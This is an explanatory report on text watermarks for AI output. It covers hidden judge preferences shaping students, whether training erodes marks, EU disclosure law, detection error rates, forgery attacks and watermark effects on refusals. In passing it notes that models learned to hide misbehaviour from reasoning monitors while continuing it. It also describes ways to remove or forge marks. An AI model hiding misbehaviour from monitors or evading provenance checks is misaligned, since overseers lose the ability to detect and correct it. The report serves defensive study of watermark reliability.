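*Radioactive Feedback*, an October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, is the clearest evidence that a small bias in scores can change a model's behaviour. If an answer was worth at least 60 points out of 100, the teacher secretly raised or lowered its score by 5 points, depending on which of two habits the answer showed. The student saw each problem once and wrote 16 answers to it.

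The researchers tested each student on two sets of problems. The table shows how much more often a student's correct answers had the favoured habit than the correct answers of a comparison student, whose teacher was the same except that it had no hidden preference.

| Student | Favoured habit | Increase on the two tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Double quotation marks in code | 17.7 and 33.3 |
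| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | "Therefore" instead of "So" in mathematics | 43.6 and 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | Double quotation marks in code | 9.8 and 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | "Therefore" instead of "So" in mathematics | 6.0 and 11.8 |

The hidden preference changed the students' accuracy by only −0.3 to +2.1 points. The preference could reverse the ranking of two answers only if their quality differed by less than 10 points.

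Li and colleagues explain the size of the effect with a simplified model of reinforcement learning. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured habit against the alternative by

e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference that the hidden preference makes to the scores and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If Δ is 10 points and β is 5, the odds rise by a factor of e², just as a green-list boost of 2 raises the odds of a green word. The formula is only a rough guide here, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers.

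The researchers also hid four preferences at once in how a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student solved problems, including whether to count cases directly or by inclusion and exclusion, and whether to use coordinates in geometry. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the teacher, the favoured methods became 15.4 percentage points more common on average. Lowering the maximum adjustment from 5 points to 1 still produced a shift of 4.2 percentage points, while raising it to 10 increased the shift only to about 17. The preferences carried over to six sets of problems that the student hadn't trained on.

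The researchers then trained the student further.

| Further training | Steps | Remaining shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on conversations | 1,024 | 15.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with another teacher | 1,024 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning on examples balanced across the preferences | 2,048 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded the opposite methods | 2,048 | 1.8 |

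Ordinary training left the four-part mark intact, and one run strengthened it. Habits of wording faded slightly more, with the largest shift towards "Therefore" falling from 64.9 to 58.4 points. Rewarding the opposite methods removed almost all of the four-part mark, but the researchers knew exactly which preferences to reverse. To have the same effect, a reward not designed to remove the mark would have to correlate with those preferences by chance.

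The experiment shows that training on a score can instil or remove a habit when the score depends on that habit, but it doesn't show that ordinary scores depend on a token watermark. The teacher could recognise quotation marks or a method of proof in the student's answers, whereas a judge reading Claude's answer can't tell which tokens the watermark key favoured.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a case closer to an accident. They made a judge model prefer one animal, such as elephants, and had it score a small student model's lists of invented syllables or numbers. The score was how probable the judge found each list, and nobody told the judge to favour anything in it. In 17 of the 46 setups that produced valid results, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one.

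The judges leaked their preferences through small details, giving higher scores to syllables that shared letters with their animal's name and to larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. The effect disappeared in the two setups where the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can shift a student even when its labels only mark which of two answers is better.

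The effects were very small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically shifted by about 7 per cent, and the student's actual choice of animal changed in only two setups. Kim and Choi found no reliable transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was much larger than the student. Similar tests with judges that favoured rude or harsh answers moved the student's implied choices by at most one percentage point.

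A judge could plausibly pass on a watermark's key in this way if it had inherited the mark. It would then assign slightly higher probability to green tokens and score them higher, which would strengthen the student's mark. Accidental optimisation would weaken the mark only if the judge scored weakly marked answers higher for some other reason, such as a bias towards short or conventional ones.

Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge's scores on the student's own outputs before training begins. A provider could also check its watermark at that stage by running the keyed detector on several answers to each prompt and seeing whether the answers with higher rewards have weaker watermarks. With 40,000 answers, even a correlation of −0.01 would be about two standard deviations from zero. Comparing answers of the same length would help distinguish a preference for shorter answers from a more direct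 effect on the watermark.

### What it would take for a model to hide its origin on purpose

None of these experiments depends on the model intending to escape detection. GRPO would have the same effect even if the model had no information about detectors. The result can look deliberate because the model steadily improves at something a person would have to plan.

A model could learn about its watermark from published documents, and, as described earlier, it has a few crude ways to weaken it. But searches have found no case of a model evading its watermark without being trained to, so there is no evidence of a motive.

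A model can also hide its identity without affecting its watermark. Companies often build products on another developer's model and instruct it to answer under the product's name. Such a model may decline to say who made it while the sampler watermarks the refusal. Evidence that models conceal their identity would therefore not show that they can hide a watermark, though it would bear on whether they might try.

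When models were penalised for misbehaviour that a monitor saw in their written reasoning, some learned to hide it from the monitor and kept misbehaving. Rewarding a model for low watermark scores would be similar in that it would lower the detector's score without changing the fact that an AI wrote the text. But a model produces its own reasoning and can learn to leave things out of it, whereas the sampler adds the watermark using a key that the model doesn't have. Concealed misbehaviour can also increase a model's reward, so training can reinforce it, while a watermark neither helps nor hinders the task. The comparison works better for marks that consist of the model's own behaviour, such as the solution methods in *Radioactive Feedback*, because the model can drop those directly.

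Researchers could test for intention by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only the prompt. Some prompts would say that a watermark could reveal the text's origin and give the model a reason to hide that origin. Others would say instead that someone will check the spelling. Any changes that selection and optimisation had made to the weights would affect the answers to both kinds of prompt. If the watermark weakened only when the model had a reason to hide the text's origin, and this held for new keys and differently worded prompts, that would be evidence of intention.

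## What can watermarks still do as a safety measure?

A watermark that training can weaken may still be useful, depending on what people use it for. A company filtering millions of webpages can tolerate missing many marked texts, but a university accusing one student must avoid a false alarm. European law now requires providers to mark text but sets no minimum detection rate.

### What European law requires

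Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given their cost and the state of the art. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and providers of older ones had until 2 December. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reported that companies risk penalties of 3 per cent of turnover.

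The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories normally combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must add to any text longer than 200 tokens.

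Signatories test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They check whether the marks survive ordinary changes such as swapped words, paraphrasing and repeated translation. They also check whether the marks resist deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. The Code sets no minimum score, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. These tests cover changes to a text after the model has written it, and the Code's robustness rules don't mention changes to the model itself.

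Signatories also have to offer a detector, generally free of charge. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts while the results are unreliable enough to mislead people. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

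### What the large providers do now

Anthropic lists 19 Claude models whose text carries its version of SynthID-Text, including several that predate the law. The mark applies worldwide, including for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region. The company warns that a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point, and that a missing mark doesn't rule out AI. Only approved organisations can use its text detector.

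Google's public checker accepts only images, video and audio, according to Opace, a digital agency that looked at Google's pages in October 2026. A reader with a suspicious letter therefore can't simply run it through Google's or Anthropic's detector.

In 2024, long before it announced textGrain, OpenAI explained why it was holding back an earlier text watermark. Nemecek and colleagues list two of its concerns: even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and detection would burden non-native speakers more because they rely more on AI to help them write. Meta has signed the Code and its researchers developed TextSeal, but publishing a scheme doesn't show that Meta's own assistant uses it.

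Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, because outsiders can't switch off the watermark in Claude or Gemini to measure its effect. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, their detector caught 39 per cent of prose answers at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. Sander and colleagues caught 89 per cent at 200 tokens with a stricter threshold. The gap may come from differences in the models and settings, or from Nemecek and colleagues' use of a simple average as the detector.

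The detector barely did better than chance on code. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told those samples apart.

The 200-token rule therefore determines when a provider must add a mark, but a detector may need much more text to reach a conclusion. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simplified SynthID-type watermark and replaced 10 per cent of the tokens at random. At 200 tokens, their detector confirmed the mark in 24 per cent of marked texts and left about two-thirds undecided. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the mark in 90 per cent. They recommend that detectors report one of three results: the evidence supports the presence of a mark, doesn't support it, or is inconclusive.

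### What a flag means, and what a missing flag means

Suppose someone checks a million documents, 100,000 of them watermarked, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unwatermarked documents. The table compares a detector that catches 90 per cent of watermarked documents with one that catches only 5 per cent because of evasion.

| | 90% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Marked documents flagged | 90,000 | 5,000 |
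| Unmarked documents flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 85% |
| Marked documents missed | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Chance that an unflagged document is marked | 1.1% | 9.6% |

Evasion weakens a negative result more than a positive one. A document that had a 10 per cent chance of being marked before the check still has a 9.6 per cent chance if the weakened detector doesn't flag it. A flag remains fairly good evidence of a watermark, because the false positive rate depends on the key and the threshold, not on the model's training.

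Flags are less useful when watermarked text is rare. If one document in a thousand is watermarked, about 5 per cent of the weakened detector's flags are correct.

The 5 per cent detection rate is close to what remained after the best trained rewriters had processed marked text, but it applies overall only if everyone uses one. If people put only a tenth of the marked documents through such a rewriter, overall detection falls from 90 to 81.5 per cent, and an unflagged document has a 2 per cent chance of being marked. A change in the model's own training could reduce detection more, because it would affect everything the model writes, including text for people who aren't trying to evade detection.

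### Telling readers that AI was involved

The public can use a watermark to identify AI-generated text only if the provider uses a sampler that adds the watermark and lets readers or their representatives use the detector. Anyone who passes the text on also has to leave most of it intact. Watermarks added during sampling suit hosted models, but a model with public weights needs a watermark built into the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning usually erases that kind of watermark.

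For hosted models, training weakens watermarks most by narrowing the model's word choices. This hurts detection most in short texts such as reviews and messages, which already contain little evidence of a watermark. Anyone determined to hide AI involvement can also have another model rewrite the text. Watermarks therefore disclose AI use mainly in long texts from people who haven't tried to remove the mark.

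Even a correct flag is easy to misread. A translation by Claude carries the mark even when the ideas and argument are a person's own. If Claude corrected only a text's punctuation, it may have added too few new words for the mark to be detected. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the professor, employer or court relying on a result is unlikely to have read the help page where Anthropic explains these limits.

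### Keeping AI text out of training data

A developer who filters a large collection of text cares about the marked documents that the detector misses. In the example, discarding every flagged document leaves 1.1 per cent of the remaining text marked, or 9.6 per cent with the weakened detector. The filter also discards 900 of the 900,000 unmarked documents, a negligible loss for the developer. Such errors would be serious in a disciplinary case but are acceptable here, and even a filter that misses half of the marked text is somewhat useful.

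The filter needs a sampling watermark and the cooperation of every large provider, because each company's key detects only that company's text. The Code lists regulators, journalists and researchers among the experts who should get access to restricted text detectors, but doesn't mention AI developers. A keyed filter can't detect AI text written before watermarks were in use or by open models that don't have one. The filter is also weakened by training that makes a model's wording more predictable, and by models trained to rewrite text.

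### Proving distillation

A provider can show that another company trained on its model's answers by testing for the watermark that the other company's model inherited. The provider needs its old keys and, ideally, an archive of the answers it sold. The other company doesn't have to cooperate, but the test works much better if that company has published its model's weights. The main threat to the test is further supervised training on clean text.

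As watermarked text spreads, a positive result will also become harder to interpret. A developer who collects public webpages will pick up some text by Claude or Gemini without opening an account with Anthropic or Google. A positive result shows that a model trained on watermarked text, but not how the developer got that text.

A provider could strengthen its case by testing the student model on two sets of answers, one that it sold to the suspected accounts and a similar one that it never released. The watermark's trace is strongest on the texts a student trained on, so a clearly stronger result for the sold answers would suggest that the developer used them. This comparison requires the provider to keep customers' answers for a long time, which may conflict with its promises to delete them.

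### Tracing misuse and stolen models

If someone uses a hosted model to write fraudulent letters, a sampling watermark can show which provider's model was probably involved, but an investigator would need account records to identify the customer. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains any information about users.

A provider could instead give every customer a different key and check which one matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether a company does this. Separate keys would threaten privacy and make false matches much more common. With a million customers and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent for each key, an unmarked text would match about a thousand keys by chance. To keep the overall rate at 0.1 per cent, each key would need a false positive rate of one in a billion. That requires a threshold of about 6 standard deviations,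 which few short texts would reach.

Watermarks are least suited to tracing a stolen model. A sampling watermark stays with the provider's sampler, whether a thief takes the weights or the model copies them to an outside computer. The owner would need a weight watermark, and the thief could probably erase most of it by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text.

### Forged marks

A watermark's false positive rate is calculated on the assumption that the writer knew nothing about the key. Spoofing breaks that assumption, because the forger has used marked text to learn some of the word choices the key favors. A p-value of one in a million then shows that the pattern isn't a coincidence, but not who put it there.

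*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could imitate another model's watermark after learning from that model's output. The attack worked well against a green-list watermark. Against SynthID-Text, the result depended heavily on the kind of text. The table gives the share of texts flagged at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Model imitating SynthID-Text | Kind of text | Unmarked text flagged | Forged text flagged |
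|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Creative writing | 6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Creative writing | 15% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Book reports | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Book reports | 7% | 6% |

The forgeries succeeded on creative writing but failed on book reports. The detector was poorly calibrated, flagging 6 to 15 per cent of unmarked text when it should have flagged 1 per cent. Each test used only about 100 texts. The creative-writing result is surprising because Pan and colleagues found no trace of SynthID-Text with a two-token window in a million tokens of text from their student model. The difference might come from the window length or repeated phrases.

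The 62 per cent success rate in *RLSpoofer* needs similar care because it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model imitating one distortion-free scheme, PF, after reinforcement learning on 100 pairs of unwatermarked and watermarked texts. A forgery counted only if the detector flagged it as watermarked and it kept roughly the original meaning. Across five models and six schemes, success ranged from 29 to 62 per cent. The schemes did not include SynthID-Text.

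The best result also seems fragile. For PF, the same model succeeded 21 per cent of the time after training on 50 pairs, 61 per cent after 100 and 25 per cent after 200. For the basic green list, plain imitation of 10,000 examples did about as well as reinforcement learning (57 against 58 per cent). But even a 25 per cent success rate is enough for a forger who can try several times and tell when an attempt has worked, which is one reason to limit access to detectors.

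A forger may not need to train a model. *RLSpoofer* describes earlier work in which people made small edits to a genuinely watermarked text so that it became harmful while the detector still detected the watermark. Providers want watermarks to survive light editing, but a watermark that does so will also survive these harmful edits.

Forgeries would hardly change the overall figures in the million-document example. If forgers targeted 1,000 of the unmarked documents and succeeded with 62 per cent of them, the share of correct flags would fall from 99 to about 98 per cent. But forgers would choose documents that matter, such as a fake statement meant to embarrass a provider or an essay meant to get a student into trouble. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a disputed flag is correct. People who did use the model could also claim that the watermark was forged.

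### Does a watermark change what a model does?

A watermark that made a model more willing to help with dangerous requests would create a safety problem. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* compared unmarked answers with answers marked by two methods, a green list and Gumbel-max. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused harmless requests more often when watermarked, with increases of 14.2 per cent for the green list and 43.5 per cent for Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave unsafe answers more often, with increases of 1.2 and 3.9 per cent respectively.

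The Gumbel-max results look odd because that scheme leaves every token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. The way the first word of the answer is chosen may explain them. At that point, the watermark window may contain only the markers that introduce the model's turn, which are the same in every conversation. A given key would then produce the same random numbers for the first word every time. Suppose that, without a watermark, a model would start with a refusal 30 per cent of the time on a group of borderline requests. Under one key it might refuse all of those requests, and under another it might refuse none. The average over many keys would still be 30 per cent, but a provider uses only one or a few.

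This would explain why the direction of the change varies between models. If so, a provider could find an unlucky key by running its safety tests with the watermark on. The experiments used a temperature of 1, and the damage became noticeable only above 0.6, so models that run at lower temperatures may be less affected.

For SynthID-Text itself, Nemecek and colleagues compared watermarked answers with unmarked ones, and two sets of unmarked answers that differed only in their random numbers. In prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers did. In code, one model passed its tests about as often with the watermark as without it. The other passed 60.7 per cent of the time with the watermark and 63.8 per cent without it, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers measured quality and correctness but not refusals.

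Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI agents, tested SynthID-Text on six models in *The Provenance Tax* (September 2026). It reports that the watermark changed which tools agents called and weakened refusals when hostile instructions were hidden in material the model read (prompt injection). The effects depended on the model and the key, which fits the explanation above. Lasso also found that opposite changes can cancel out in an average score, so it counted how many individual answers changed.

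That count needs to be compared with the count from two unmarked runs, because random sampling also changes individual answers. Lasso says that on some models the watermark changed more behaviour than a change of temperature did. Providers therefore have reason to test their own agents, but Lasso has a commercial interest in finding such risks, and its result doesn't show that watermarks generally make models less safe.

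### Protecting the mark during training

Providers can remove the most direct pressure on a model to evade its watermark by never using a keyed detector's score as a reward. They can also leave the watermark off during training. Neither measure stops the model's wording from becoming more predictable. A style detector used as a reward might also still have picked up traces of the key.

Outside access to the detector creates a similar risk. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release detection scores instead of simple verdicts, so independent researchers can check the companies' claims. But a detailed score is also what someone would need to train a model to evade the mark. Training on 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each would take 160,000 queries, which a provider could notice or block by limiting requests. Such a limit wouldn't stop the rewriters that learned to remove marks without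 access to the provider's detector.

Providers should also measure the watermark before and after each stage of training. To do this, they can give the old and new models the same prompts under the same key, then compare answers of equal length and similar entropy. If the new model's mark is weaker in this matched comparison, training may have taught the model something about the key. If the mark is weaker only in the full answers, the model has probably become briefer or more predictable. Providers need both comparisons because readers see the full answers. With 1,000 answers from each model, a fall in detection from 80 to 75 per cent would be about 2.7 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance.

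A simulation by Delbianco and colleagues shows why the comparison should account for entropy. They replaced 15 per cent of the tokens in two groups of 1,600-token texts, one with about half as much evidence per token as the other. The detector reached no decision on 5 per cent of texts in the stronger group and 52 per cent in the weaker one.

They also calibrated a detector on unedited text and then used it on edited text. It should have missed about 10 per cent of marked texts, but it reported that the evidence didn't support a mark for 80 to 99.8 per cent of them. A model update that weakened the mark could cause the same kind of error, so a provider should recalibrate its detector after each update.

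### Changing keys and keeping other records

Changing keys regularly protects against both forgers and a model that has learned the old key. But the provider has to keep the old keys because signatories who replace a detector must still be able to detect content they marked earlier. With the open version of SynthID-Text, each configuration also needs its own trained detector, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

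Phan and colleagues warn that accepting many keys raises the risk of false alarms. If a detector tries ten keys with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent each, it wrongly flags about 1 per cent of unmarked text. In the million-document example, false flags rise from 900 to about 9,000, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 99 to 91 per cent. The provider can prevent this by using a stricter threshold for each key, but the detector will then miss more marked text.

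Rotating keys also makes distillation harder to prove, because it dilutes each key's trace, as mixing several teachers does. If a student trains on text marked with ten keys in equal shares, the provider would need about ten times as much of the student's text as with a single key, even after combining the results for all ten. This is an estimate from the formulas, but it suggests that a provider concerned about copying shouldn't change keys too often.

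If a company logs its model's answers, or a fingerprint of each one, it can check whether a disputed passage came from its system. This check doesn't depend on word choice or on anything the model has learned. Logs are especially useful against forgery, because a forged text can carry the watermark without appearing in the records. But a missing record is convincing only if the company logs everything and keeps it long enough. Under the Code, logging is optional and can't replace a watermark, and signatories who use it must let users control what is stored and for how long.

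Signed metadata, which training doesn't affect, can add evidence if the content is still in its original file. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone look for Claude's signature in a file without uploading it, but the tool doesn't check text. Editing can make the signature and the watermark contradict each other, so an investigator has to know what each one covers.

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider checking itself. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders currently can't verify how companies set up their watermarks, manage their keys or calibrate their detectors. They want accredited auditors to inspect the keys, and they want people to be able to dispute a result without relying only on the company that produced it. European regulators can already ask signatories for compliance documents and access to their detectors. They could use that access to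 compare a model's watermark before and after a major round of training.
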